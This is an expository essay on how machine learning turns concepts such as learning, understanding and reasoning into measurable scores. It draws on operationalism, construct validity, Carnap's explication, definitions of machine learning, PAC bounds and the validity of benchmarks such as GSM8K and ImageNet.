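# Operationalising understanding and interpretability in machine learning without losing their meaning

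## What it means to operationalise a concept

To operationalise a concept is to choose the procedures and scores used to measure it. Schools operationalise ability by setting examinations, and hospitals operationalise pain by asking patients to rate it from nought to ten. Machine learning researchers do the same with words borrowed from human life. They say that a system learns, that it understands English, or that people can interpret its workings, and they support the claim with a number. It is much harder to settle whether the number is good evidence for the claim than to check the number itself. Physicists, psychologists and philosophers had worked on that problem for decades before machine learning researchers faced it.

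### Bridgman's operations

Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist, gave the most radical account of how a concept relates to its measurement. He studied matter at pressures up to nearly a hundred times greater than anyone had produced before. The existing gauges broke down, so he had to devise new ones and then ask what justified still calling the quantity they measured "pressure". Hasok Chang, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Operationalism* (2009), names Einstein as the other influence on Bridgman. Physicists had long described distant events as simultaneous, but Einstein showed that this had no fixed meaning until someone specified a procedure for judging it.

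Bridgman drew the general conclusion in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927): "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". His main example was length. A ruler can measure a table but not the distance to the moon, which astronomers measure by timing a light signal there and back. Bridgman held that the two procedures strictly define two concepts, which ought to have separate names. He let physicists use a single name where the procedures gave the same numbers over the range in which both worked, but he regarded this as a practical convenience, not as proof of one underlying quantity.

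Psychologists took up the idea more enthusiastically than physicists did. Behaviourists wanted to rid their subject of introspection, and "operationism" gave them a principled reason to do it. Edward Tolman, who studied problem-solving in rats, operationalised hunger as the time since the last feeding because he needed something he could control in an experiment. He did not deny that hunger is a feeling.

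The standard objection to Bridgman's rule is that it fragments science. If every procedure defines its own concept, there are as many temperatures as kinds of thermometer, and the philosopher Carl Hempel complained in 1966 that concepts would multiply without end. Laws link concepts to one another, and a science with a separate concept for each instrument would have very few laws. Chang points out that this objection assumes the different procedures measure one thing, which Bridgman thought scientists had to demonstrate. His caution is worth keeping in machine learning, where two tests can both be labelled "reasoning" even though no one has shown that they measure the same thing.

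The philosopher Donald Gillies raises a more serious objection. If a procedure defines a concept, it is valid by convention, so nobody can ask whether it measures the concept well. On this view, Tolman could never have discovered that hours without food is a poor measure of hunger. Bridgman admitted in 1938 that his formula was "obviously going too far when taken out of context".

An operational definition can be read in two ways. On the definitional reading, "hunger" simply means hours since feeding, so measuring those hours cannot fail to measure hunger. The evidential reading treats hours since feeding as a sign of hunger that is better in some circumstances than in others, and that further research may show to be misleading. Uljana Feest, a historian and philosopher of psychology, argues that working psychologists mostly meant something like the evidential reading. They were stating,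 partially and provisionally, which observations they would take as indicators.

Either reading is acceptable if people use it consistently. Suppose a laboratory defines "understanding" as a score above 90 per cent on some quiz. A model that scores 95 per cent then understands in that sense, but nothing further follows. The laboratory should not answer critics with "that is just how we define it" and then tell customers that the model understands their contracts. The customers take the score as evidence of something beyond the quiz, and the laboratory's definition doesn't remove the need to check that evidence.

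### Construct validity

In the 1950s, psychologists worked out how to check whether a test measures the concept it is meant to measure. The founding text is *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955). A construct is a property that researchers cannot observe directly and must infer from several observations. Anxiety is one, and so is hunger if it means more than hours without food. Cronbach and Meehl remark that a researcher who thinks of hunger as a need of the body's tissues will not accept hours without food as equivalent, since that measure ignores how much energy the animal has spent. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of the named construct.

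Their worked example uses an imaginary test, X. Scores on X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an examination. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one.) If X is used only to predict sweating, that figure and a description of the experiment are enough. But if a psychologist says that X measures proneness to anxiety, more evidence is needed, because X might instead measure academic ambition, and ambitious students might sweat over failure. In the example, X also correlates 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of who is tense. Patients with anxiety states score higher on it than other groups. It hardly correlates with social class or vocational aims, which would be odd if it measured ambition. The case that X measures anxiety rests on all these results together, since no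 single one settles the matter.

Cronbach and Meehl call the web of laws that ties a construct to observations and to other constructs its "nomological network". People have to share this network before they can agree on whether a test measures the construct. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence can convince the first that a test does not measure aggressiveness and the second that it does. Disputes over whether machine learning models understand often have this form.

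Validity also comes in degrees, and sometimes one can put rough bounds on it. Suppose that by "creativity" psychologists mean something independent of knowledge, and that a supposed creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetical knowledge. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation in scores that the two tests have in common, so at least 16 per cent of the variation (setting aside random error) has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with performance on a laboratory puzzle that requires some creativity, 36 per cent is a tentative lower bound on the share that reflects creativity. That share would then be somewhere between 36 and 84 per cent, which is a wide range, but reporting it is more honest than calling the test "validated".

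Later writers sort the evidence into several types of validity. A test has content validity if it covers the important parts of the construct and little else. It has convergent validity if its scores agree with other good measures of the same construct, and discriminant validity if its scores do not merely track some other property that the construct is supposed to differ from. It has predictive validity if its scores forecast something outside the test that should be related to the construct. Cronbach and Meehl listed content and predictive validity as separate kinds alongside construct validity. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) summarises more recent work, which treats all four types as parts of construct validity.

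Campbell and Fiske (1959) introduced convergent and discriminant validity in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, which advised researchers to measure several traits by several methods and compare all the correlations. In one of their examples, which used 1934 data on schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with classmates' ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The correlations depended far more on who did the measuring, and how, than on the trait.

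Validity differs from reliability, which is the consistency of a measure. A bathroom scale that reads three kilograms too heavy every morning is reliable but not valid. Campbell and Fiske define reliability as agreement between two very similar ways of measuring the same trait, and validity as agreement between two very different ways. Getting the same score from ten runs of a test on the same model therefore shows only that the test is reliable.

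### From a word to a score

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, brought this tradition to the evaluation of generative AI by adapting Adcock and Collier's 2001 scheme. The adapted scheme has four levels. The background concept is everything people mean by a word, including conflicting meanings. The systematised concept is one explicit definition, which also states how the concept appears in things people can observe. The instrument is whatever produces the scores, such as questions, instructions to annotators and marking rules, and the scores themselves are the measurements.

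Separating the levels makes it possible to separate two disputes. The first is whether the definition captures what people care about, which people can debate without technical training. The second is whether the instrument captures the definition, which is a job for specialists. According to Wallach and colleagues, machine-learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument without settling on a definition, so nobody can tell which dispute they are having. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, more than half of which had a contested definition or none.

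A good example is GSM8K, a benchmark, meaning a fixed task and scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, introduced it as a collection of about 8,500 school word problems, with roughly 1,000 set aside for testing.

The background concept, mathematical reasoning, covers proving a theorem, spotting a pattern, judging that an answer cannot be right and explaining a method to someone else. Education researchers disagree about its boundaries. People also evaluate models for different purposes. Branford and Kraft observe that a software engineer may want to know how accurate a model will be in one application, while a cognitive scientist wants to compare the model with human thinking.

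Cobbe and colleagues never wrote out a full systematised concept for GSM8K, but their design principles imply that it is the ability to read a short problem in everyday English, work out what it asks, and reach a number in two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. The problems require almost nothing beyond early algebra, and a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve them all. Wallach and colleagues list GSM8K among several mathematics benchmarks whose systematisation is mostly incomplete, with the definition not clearly separated from the choice of problems.

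The instrument consists of the test problems, the reference answers and a rule that gives the model a point if its final number matches the reference exactly, with no credit for the working. Smaller details are also part of the instrument. In the 2021 experiments, a calculator did any calculation that the model marked in the right way, so the score only partly measured arithmetic. The format of the answer mattered even more. A model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) solved 20.6 per cent of the problems after training to write out its steps, but 5.2 per cent after training to give only the answer.

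Those percentages are the measurements. They are of historical interest only, but they show that getting from the word to the number takes several steps, each of which can fail. Cobbe and colleagues note that some solutions reach the right answer by flawed reasoning. Correct reasoning can also be marked wrong, as it would be on one of the three sample problems in their paper. Tina buys three 12-packs of soda for a party of six, herself included. Half of the people drink three each, two drink four each and one drinks five, so they drink 9 + 8 + 5 = 22 of the 36 sodas and 14 are left. The printed solution adds a stray 3 to the number drunk and gives the answer as 11. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2 per cent of the problems contain serious errors, which hardly matters when two models score 20 and 50 per cent but matters a good deal when they score 97 and 98.

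Other doubts concern the concept. Wallach and colleagues cite evidence that scores on some mathematical tests correlate with how often particular numbers occur in a model's training data. This is a failure of discriminant validity, because that frequency should have nothing to do with reasoning. Reading ability is harder to classify. Cronbach and Meehl warned that if pupils fail a mathematics test because they misread the questions, a low score no longer means what it seemed to mean. But in GSM8K, interpreting the question is a large part of the intended difficulty. Whether a misreading counts as a failure of mathematical reasoning or as noise depends on the systematised concept, and this is the best reason for writing that concept down.

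How much this matters depends on the claim. A high score is direct evidence that a model gets the right answers to school word problems of this kind. It is weaker evidence that the model's reasoning is sound, since the marking rule doesn't cover the reasoning, and on its own it is poor evidence of how well the model handles proofs.

### Replacing a concept on purpose

Every systematised concept leaves out part of the background concept. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap did not consider this a defect in itself. He called the deliberate replacement of a vague concept with a more exact one "explication". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, lists his four requirements. The new concept should be exact, similar enough to the old one to do its job in the relevant context, fruitful, and as simple as the other three requirements allow. By "fruitful",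 Carnap meant above all that people can state general laws with the concept. All four requirements are matters of degree, and similarity may give way to the others. For example, biologists stopped counting whales as fish because the narrower concept of fish served biology better. Carnap's standard example of explication is the replacement of "warmer", as judged by touch, with temperature. The thing that feels warmer usually does have the higher temperature, thermometers supply exact rules, and temperature appears in simple laws about gases.

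The philosopher P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that to answer a philosophical question by replacing a concept with a more precise one is "to change the subject". Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, shows that the objection is stronger than this phrase suggests. Suppose a plate feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. It can't be both, and there seems no reason to say that only one of them is mistaken, so the plate seems to be neither. If we replace "warm" with "has a high temperature", the puzzle no longer arises, because a thermometer reading need not match what anybody feels. But we still don't know what was wrong with the original argument, or why it seemed convincing.

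Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, which is useful for many jobs. A bacteriologist who needs very thin slices uses a microtome instead, and nobody would accuse the bacteriologist of evading the problem of how to use a pocketknife. The philosopher Patrick Maher, who is on Carnap's side, saw that the analogy fails, because the bacteriologist's problem was never about the pocketknife, whereas Strawson's philosopher was asking about ordinary language.

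Maher's own reply is stronger. He says we can answer the question for the exact concept and then apply that answer to the ordinary one. Trying to be exact often reveals that the original question was ambiguous. If the two concepts have agreed elsewhere, an answer about one is some reason to expect the same answer about the other. We can also translate the exact argument into ordinary words and see whether it is still persuasive. Pinder accepts this use of explication, but adds that it works only while the ordinary concept remains in use alongside the new one. A researcher who has discarded the ordinary concept can no longer apply the answer to it.

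This seems the right way to divide the cases in machine learning. When astronomers redefined "planet" and excluded Pluto, they wanted a sensible classification of objects in the solar system, so it would have been silly to complain that they had not illuminated the everyday idea. Researchers who define a narrow kind of "understanding" to compare two systems are in the same position. But if they then announce that machines understand, and expect the public to take the word in its ordinary sense, Strawson's objection that a new definition doesn't illuminate the ordinary concept applies to them. They need to show how their narrow definition bears on ordinary understanding, which is hard because philosophers disagree about what the ordinary concept is.

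### How a concept and its measure correct each other

The history of temperature shows that a concept and its measurement shape each other. In the eighteenth century the English potter Josiah Wedgwood wanted to measure the heat of his kilns, which were hot enough to boil mercury and melt glass. He noticed that clay shrinks at such heats, and built a scale that assumed the shrinkage was proportional to temperature above red heat. Chang reports that when Wedgwood converted his scale to Fahrenheit, using the expansion of silver to connect the two, his air furnace came out at 21,877°F. The chemist John Frederic Daniell objected that anyone who had worked with silver crucibles knew that silver melts soon after it glows bright red, whereas Wedgwood's figures put its melting point at four and a half times a full red heat.

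Daniell used what people already knew about fuel, fires and melting metal to show that the clay scale had gone wrong, so his objection did not depend on a better thermometer. Chang concludes that a concept has a network of uses, many of which involve no measurement, and that people can judge a new measure by how well it fits those uses. Read strictly, Bridgman's 1927 formula would have given Daniell no grounds to object, because Wedgwood would simply have defined something new.

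A measure can also be used to correct the judgments it was first checked against. Cronbach and Meehl point out that the idea of temperature began with touch, and that people first trusted mercury thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with it. But different observers got the same reading, samples of one material melted at nearly the same temperature every time, and the kinetic theory of gases eventually explained why the mercury expanded. By then, people believed the thermometer when it disagreed with the hand. Cronbach and Meehl draw a parallel with intelligence tests, which psychologists first valued because the scores agreed with teachers' opinions and later trusted over the teachers. That parallel is weaker, because in drawing it they offer no counterpart to the steady melting points or the kinetic theory. Without similar support, psychologists have only replaced the teachers'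 authority with the test's.

A score for understanding or interpretability could in principle become trustworthy enough to override ordinary judgement, as thermometer readings did. Until then, the score has to be checked against the ordinary concept, by asking whether it still supports the inferences for which people use the word. Someone who hears that a model can do multi-step mathematical reasoning will expect it to cope when the names and numbers in a problem change, and to have reached its right answers for good reasons. An operationalisation preserves the meaning of that phrase if a high score makes those expectations reasonable, and if its makers state which of them it does not cover.

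## How "learning" came to mean improvement on a measured task

Machine learning researchers have operationalised "learning" more thoroughly than any other word for a human ability. They can define it in one sentence and prove theorems about it, and few still argue over what it means. It is worth studying before "understanding" because we can see which parts of the everyday concept survived.

### Learning before the scores

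Andrew and Kathleen Booth, who built several early British computers, used the phrase "machine learning" in a 1953 textbook. The roboticist Rodney Brooks traces the phrase to a later paper, published in 1959 by Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer whose program improved at checkers with practice. Mendon-Plasek (2023), in *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning*, a history of the period, shows that the Booths and some of their contemporaries wanted more from a learning machine than a better score.

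The physicist Donald MacKay wanted machines to be original. In 1951 he listed independence of opinion, preferences and even prejudices among the marks of a human mind, and he thought a machine might acquire something like them from its own experience. Random noise would occasionally give the machine a bright idea, which it could then follow up logically. Two such machines might draw different conclusions from the same data, and on Mendon-Plasek's reading neither could be objective.

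In 1952, Anthony Oettinger described two learning programs. The first could answer which shop stocked a given article. Oettinger argued that it would pass Turing's imitation game, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by questioning them, if the judge could ask only that question. He still thought it was the more limited program, because it did exactly what he had instructed it to do. The second program took in a number and replied with another, and a person then entered a third to signal approval or disapproval. Over time it formed habits that nobody had specified. Oettinger let old habits fade and added random fluctuations so that the program would sometimes make mistakes, which made it possible to teach it something new.

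The Booths ranked intelligence by capacity for creative work. The rarest kind, in their view, was producing ideas that nobody could deduce from known data. They suggested that a genius told that the moon is made of green cheese might go beyond accepting or rejecting the claim and find a law of nature by thinking it through.

Before the 1980s, researchers in pattern recognition seldom defended a program by citing the percentage of items it labelled correctly. According to Mendon-Plasek, they knew such percentages were a very poor way to compare systems, because data and methods varied so much.

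Three cases cannot represent a whole decade, and the programs fell far short of the ambitions behind them. Oettinger's second program only associated some numbers with others, and he wrote that he "had hoped for better results". There was also no agreed way to tell whether a program had been original, so nobody could show that programs were becoming more original.

### Simon's definition and its counterexamples

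The survey *Models of Learning Systems* (1978) still listed "many overlapping and sometimes contradictory definitions" of terms in this area. In *Why Should Machines Learn?* (1983), the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon defined learning more simply, as an adaptive change that lets a system do the same task, or another from the same population, "more efficiently and more effectively the next time".

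This definition keeps several features of the everyday concept of learning: the change lasts, it is an improvement, and it carries over to similar tasks. But the definition doesn't specify where the change came from or whether the system knows anything new.

In *Learning*, Scott (1983) gives counterexamples to equating learning with improvement on a task. If Scott puts a new blade in his razor, he shaves better but hasn't learned anything. A reader told that Scott was born on a Tuesday has learned something, but it is hard to think of any task that the reader will now do better. Excluding useless facts wouldn't solve the problem, because a useless fact can become useful later. A visitor who notices a town's library has no use for knowing where it is until a stranger asks for directions.

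Scott preferred to define learning as the organisation of experience, in which a system builds a record of its past dealings with its environment that it can retrieve and interpret. This definition handles both the razor and the Tuesday examples, but it gives no way to rank learners. It may also be too broad. In *On Rationality and Learning*, Doyle (1988) objected to a similar definition because it would count memorising the shape of the 20,000th leaf one sees, which merely clogs the memory.

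Simon's definition also doesn't distinguish getting faster from knowing more. Dietterich, in *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs*, a chapter from the late 1980s, illustrates the difference with a program that decides whether one object can safely go on top of another. The program starts with a correct but slow theory. It then uses examples to derive a shortcut, multiplying each object's volume by its density and comparing the results. The program is now much quicker, but it could already have reached the same verdicts given enough time, so in Dietterich's terms it has gained no knowledge. Simon's definition counts this as learning because the program is more efficient.

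### Mitchell's three letters

Most students now meet the definition of learning given by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell (1997). In it, a program learns from experience E if E improves its performance on a class of tasks T, as measured by P. For a checkers program, T is playing checkers, P might be the share of games it wins, and E might be games against itself.

Mitchell's definition fixes two of the faults in Simon's. It requires experience, which rules out the razor, since a new blade does not come from practice at shaving. It also names the task and the measure, which resolves a puzzle Scott raised about Samuel's program. The program got better at beating weak opponents by playing them but became worse against strong ones. Simon's definition seems to make this both learning and not learning. Under Mitchell's, the program learned with respect to one set of tasks but not another.

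Kodelja (2019), in *Is Machine Learning Real Learning?*, quotes Mitchell's remark that his definition is broad enough to cover most of what we ordinarily call learning tasks. It also covers cases that few people would call learning. Riddle (1999), in course notes on Mitchell's book, points out that it admits a database whose answers improve because users keep correcting the entries.

The definition also does not specify which examples of the task to test on. Suppose a program stores 1,000 emails that people have labelled as spam or not spam, and classifies an email by looking up its stored label. If we test it on the same 1,000 emails, it scores 100 per cent. Its performance has improved with experience, so by the definition it has learned to recognise spam, even though it cannot classify new emails.

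The usual remedy is held-out test data. Researchers keep some labelled emails out of training and calculate P only on those. The memoriser has no stored answer for them and has to guess. People who hear that a program has learned to recognise spam expect it to cope with emails it hasn't seen, and this test brings that expectation back into the measure.

For example, one version of Samuel's program simply saved the board positions it met and their scores. It soon played the opening well and avoided most of the obvious traps at the end, but it was always poor in the middle game, presumably because positions there rarely repeat.

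A program that only memorises can still pass a test on held-out data if its look-up table covers every possible input. The held-out emails also normally come from the same source as the training emails, so a good score is weak evidence of how the program will perform when spammers change their methods.

### How many examples are enough

In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant defined a mathematical criterion for success on unseen cases, called "probably approximately correct" learning. Dietterich explains that it allows for two kinds of error. "Approximately" means the learned rule may be wrong on a small share, ε, of new cases. "Probably" means there is a small chance, δ, that the training examples are so unrepresentative that the rule does much worse.

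In a simple case, the learner chooses from a finite set of rules, H, one of which is exactly right. The m training examples are independent random draws from the same source as future cases, and the learner picks any rule that agrees with all of them. How large does m have to be?

Call a rule bad if it is wrong on more than a share ε of cases. The chance that a bad rule agrees with one random example is less than 1 − ε, so the chance that it agrees with all m is less than $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them survives is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$. To keep this chance no higher than δ, it is enough that

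$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|H| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

Imagine a spam filter that checks emails for 20 words. Each rule is a list of some of these words, and the filter calls an email spam if it contains every word on the list. Each word is either on the list or off it, so there are 2<sup>20</sup> rules, a little over a million. Let ε and δ both be 0.05. Then ln|H| is about 13.86 and ln(1/δ) is about 3.00. Their sum divided by 0.05 is 337.2, so 338 examples suffice. With at least 95 per cent probability, the chosen rule will be wrong on at most 5 per cent of future emails. Doubling the number of rules would add only about 14 examples.

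The same calculation shows what is wrong with memorising. A memoriser would accept any labelling of the million or so possible combinations, not just those given by lists of words. There are 2 to the power of 2<sup>20</sup> labellings, for which the formula gives about 14.5 million examples, nearly fourteen times the number of combinations. That many examples would be enough, but the formula doesn't prove that a memoriser needs them all. Still, after 338 examples, a memoriser has stored the labels of at most 338 combinations and has no basis for predicting the rest.

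### The objection that this is not real learning

In 2018 the AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord and three colleagues argued that machine learning is not real learning. Information Age, a technology news site, retells their example of a pupil who comes home and says she has learned the factorial function. (The factorial of 4 is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or 24.) Her parent tests her to see whether she really has.

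According to Kodelja, Bringsjord and his colleagues think a person has learned the factorial function only if she understands its formal definition, can produce its value for every natural number, and can prove that those values are correct. A program trained on numbers and their factorials might do well on held-out numbers, and so have learned the function by Mitchell's definition of learning, without having the function's formal definition or a proof.

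Bringsjord and his colleagues concluded that no existing form of machine learning met their conditions. That conclusion is out of date, because a current language model can state the definition of the factorial, write a program that computes it and prove the program correct, though whether the model understands the definition is a harder question. Their point about the technical definition has held up better, because a model can still score highly on held-out examples without giving a definition or a proof.

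They also accused AI researchers of trying "to trample ordinary language and ordinary meaning" in the formal sciences. This seems overstated, because their own standard is stricter than the ordinary meaning of "learning". Their conditions suit a student of mathematics, but a child can learn to swim without proving anything. Kodelja reports that they also find no real learning in conditioning, in learning by observation or in several other things psychologists call learning.

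Later critics have called "machine learning" a misnomer for different reasons. They draw on theories that tie learning to agency and social practice, and argue that what algorithms do is different in kind, so using a human word for it misleads the public. But the word was never reserved for humans, since, as Kodelja notes, almost nobody denies that animals learn.

Kodelja thinks that whether machines learn depends on how learning is defined, and that machine learning is a lower sort of learning. If Samuel's position-saving program learned by rote as truly as people do, then more advanced programs learn too. But Kodelja also cites the philosopher D. W. Hamlyn, who held that even a person learning by rote has to understand what is going on. If Hamlyn is right, Samuel's program is not a clear case of rote learning as people do it.

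The simplest defence of the field's usage is that "learning" is a technical term, like "work" in physics. Someone who holds a heavy box still for an hour does no work in the physicist's sense, and nobody thinks physicists are wrong. Scott thought this defence possible in 1983, but also thought it foolish to ignore common usage, since the things people call learning probably have something in common.

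The defence fails once people draw conclusions that only the ordinary sense supports, as it did for the laboratory that defined "understanding" as a quiz score. Suppose a hospital buys a system that "learned to diagnose pneumonia" from a million X-rays. In the technical sense, this means that its score on held-out X-rays rose with training. But when doctors hear that a new colleague has learned to diagnose pneumonia, they expect that person to go on learning from the hospital's patients and to notice if a new scanner produces strange images. The system might do both, but neither follows from its having learned in the technical sense. Mitchell's remark about ordinary usage makes the defence harder still, because the remark is a claim about the everyday concept.

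### An audit of "autonomous learning"

People expect a learner to go on learning, but Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) argue in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that today's models "learn essentially nothing" once people are using them. Engineers choose the data, design the training and decide when to build a new model, so the ability to learn lies largely with them. Mitchell's definition counts improvement with experience as learning, whoever arranges the experience.

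Dupoux and colleagues want machines that learn autonomously, and propose a design with three parts. System A learns by observing, and System B by acting and seeing what happens. System M switches between the two and selects the data. They suggest testing the whole design by comparing how fast it learns with how fast humans do. Researchers could count the trials it needs to learn a new video game, or the hours of exposure it needs to learn a language as well as a child does.

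Kalaitzidis (2026), in *The Evaluation Trap*, argues that these tests bring back the theory that the design was meant to replace, namely that learning is improvement at specified tasks, measured on held-out data from the same distribution. Kalaitzidis reaches this conclusion through a four-step audit. The auditor states the claimed ability, identifies the theories of learning behind the claim, works out what a system would need if those theories were true, and asks whether the proposed tests could tell such a system from one that gets the same scores in another way.

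Cybernetics, the study of control through feedback, treats learning as the continual correction of errors in response to the environment. Counting trials cannot show whether a system learned this way, because one with vast experience of similar games might master a new game in a few trials by relying on what it already knew. Kalaitzidis proposes disrupting the feedback during the test, because a system that depends on feedback should then adapt less well. Similarly, researchers could test whether a system selects its own data by comparing it with one whose data somebody else selects.

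This criticism of the tests is sound, and the remedies are sensible, though experiments have yet to show that they work. Other parts of the audit go too far. Kalaitzidis says that System B lacks real-time feedback from the environment, but Dupoux and colleagues describe a loop in which Systems A and B update themselves by interacting with it. Measuring how quickly a system learns is also a real change from measuring its final performance. Kalaitzidis requires a test to single out one mechanism, which is more than many claims about learning need. A company that wants a robot to pick up new chores quickly can count the trials it takes to learn each one. But Dupoux and colleagues also hope that such systems will serve as models of how living things learn, and for that purpose the mechanism matters a great deal.

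### What the definition gained and lost

Narrowing the definition was probably worthwhile, despite what it left out. Once two groups agree on the task, the measure and the held-out examples, they can find out whose program does better, even if they agree about nothing else. In the late 1980s, Dietterich already welcomed the use of common data sets as a "healthy development". The definition also led to theorems, which was Carnap's main test of whether a new concept is fruitful. MacKay's idea of originality was richer, but nobody could have used it to work out how many examples a machine needs.

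The main loss is that someone other than the learner has to supply the experience, the task and the measure. Doyle made this complaint about Valiant's theory in 1988. In life, learning includes deciding what to learn about, which evidence to trust and when to stop. Most people who buy a camera, for example, want to learn how to use it, not how it works. Valiant's learner can't choose what to learn because its target is fixed from the start.

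A learning program also can't decide that its target was poor. Doyle mentions that people changed their definition of a mammal when they discovered egg-laying mammals. A program that did the same would score worse, because the test would still use the old labels. The Booths had hoped for machines that could change the question in this way. Researchers can make choosing the data or the question a scored task of its own, but then they have to decide in advance what counts as a good choice.

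## Working out what a benchmark score is evidence for

Mitchell's definition of learning requires a task and a measure of performance on it. Since the late 1980s, machine learning researchers have used common tasks and measures so that anyone can compare their system with others. The scores show which system did best on the shared test. People usually want to know more, such as whether the system can reason or would be useful in an office, and they need other evidence for that.

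### The shared test

Measurement-driven engineering means repeatedly changing a system and scoring it, with a better score as the main evidence of progress. First, an organiser publishes a task and training examples, such as labelled photographs, but hides the test examples so that nobody can train on them. The organiser scores each entry with a single metric, such as the share of photographs it labels correctly, and publishes the scores as a ranking. Other groups then adopt the highest-scoring system, change something and enter again.

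Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, credits DARPA, the US military's research agency, with making this routine a convention. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that in DARPA's first speech-to-text benchmark, in 1987, the most advanced AI systems did no better than "dumb" statistical methods, which helped to dry up funding for AI. By contrast, interest in neural networks took off after an eight-layer network easily beat its rivals on a 2012 benchmark for classifying photographs from a collection called ImageNet.

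Nobody had to settle what hearing or seeing is before accepting either result. A group with an unfashionable method could win without persuading anyone that the method was sensible, and a famous group could lose. Rerunning a test also takes much less work than resolving a disagreement about theory.

A benchmark's ranking of models can hold up better on new data than the scores do. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and three colleagues collected new test photographs by following the original procedure as closely as they could. The models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, so the old scores were too high as estimates of accuracy on new photographs. But the order of the models hardly changed, so the old ranking would still have been a good guide for choosing a model.

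The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who published a book on benchmarks in 2026, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". Quanta Magazine reports that he believes benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be fixed, and that he has studied why they drove progress anyway. Stable rankings are probably part of the answer, since researchers who copy the best-performing methods mainly need to know which methods those are.

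Language models have made benchmark results harder to interpret. Kearns explains that the training and test examples originally came from a single collection. Developers now train language models on huge amounts of internet text, and evaluators write separate questions to test particular abilities. Valiant's guarantee doesn't cover this arrangement, because it assumes that training examples and future cases come from the same source. Recht's result doesn't settle the matter either, because the researchers made the new photographs as similar to the old ones as they could. A ranking on school word problems may well hold for new school word problems, but that wouldn't show that it holds for mathematics in general.

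### What benchmark makers report

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), the review of 445 benchmarks that Branford and Kraft cited, examined how benchmark makers justify such wider claims. The team started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and used keywords and a language model to narrow them down to 522. Then 29 experts read those papers and kept 445.

Of these, 78.2 per cent defined what they set out to measure. But 47.8 per cent of the definitions were contested, so only about 41 per cent of the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. Evidence that the benchmark was valid appeared in 53.4 per cent, a generous count that includes cases where authors merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Only 35.2 per cent compared the benchmark with others on a similar subject, which is a basic step in checking convergent validity.

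Only 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. This omission weakens even the rankings. Suppose that one model answers 87 per cent of 1,000 questions correctly and another answers 85 per cent. If we treat the two results as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.87 \times 0.13}{1000} + \frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{1000}} \approx 0.016$$

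or about 1.6 percentage points. A 95 per cent interval for the first model's lead then runs from about −1 to +5 points, so the second model might really be better. Researchers can often narrow the interval by comparing the two models question by question, but they have to do the calculation first.

The review itself relies on experts' coding of each paper, which is noisy. Each paper had one main reviewer, but Bean and colleagues had a random 46 papers reviewed twice. The average agreement was 0.524, where 0 is what random answers would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. On a yes-or-no question, that is equivalent to two reviewers giving the same answer about 76 per cent of the time.

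Experts can disagree about how well a benchmark is defined. Wallach and colleagues listed GSM8K among the benchmarks with a mostly incomplete definition, whereas Bean and colleagues think its makers made the scope of the test clear. The finding that few papers use statistics would probably hold despite this much disagreement, but it would be unwise to read much into a difference as small as that between 53 and 48 per cent.

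The review also covers only conference papers up to 2024, which leaves out benchmarks that AI companies release themselves. The language model that did the first screening may have wrongly discarded some papers. A benchmark can also be valid even if its makers never explained why, so we cannot infer how many benchmarks are valid from figures on what their makers reported.

### From many scores to one ability

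One way to get evidence of validity is to study many benchmarks together. If several tests measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others. They should have less of an advantage on a geography quiz. Psychologists look for such patterns with latent factor models. The simplest is

$$x = Lf + e$$

Here x is the list of one model's scores on all the benchmarks, and f is the model's level on each of a smaller number of underlying abilities, or "factors". L is a table of "loadings", which are the strengths of each factor's effect on each score. e contains the effects of anything specific to one benchmark, such as confusing instructions.

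Suppose a benchmark of word problems has a loading of 0.6 on arithmetic and 0.3 on reading. A model that is one unit above average in arithmetic and two units above average in reading should score 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.2 units above average, plus the error e. Researchers can't observe L or f directly, so they estimate them from the scores of many models by finding values that would make the observed pattern of scores likely.

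Kearns describes two earlier studies in which one factor dominated. Ilić and Gignac found a factor that accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variation in benchmark results, and named it "Artificial General Ability". In a study by Burnell and colleagues, the largest factor correlated 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's number of parameters. Kearns suspected that such factors largely reflected model size. A researcher who gave athletic tests to children of all ages together might similarly mistake a factor that mostly reflected age for "general athletic ability".

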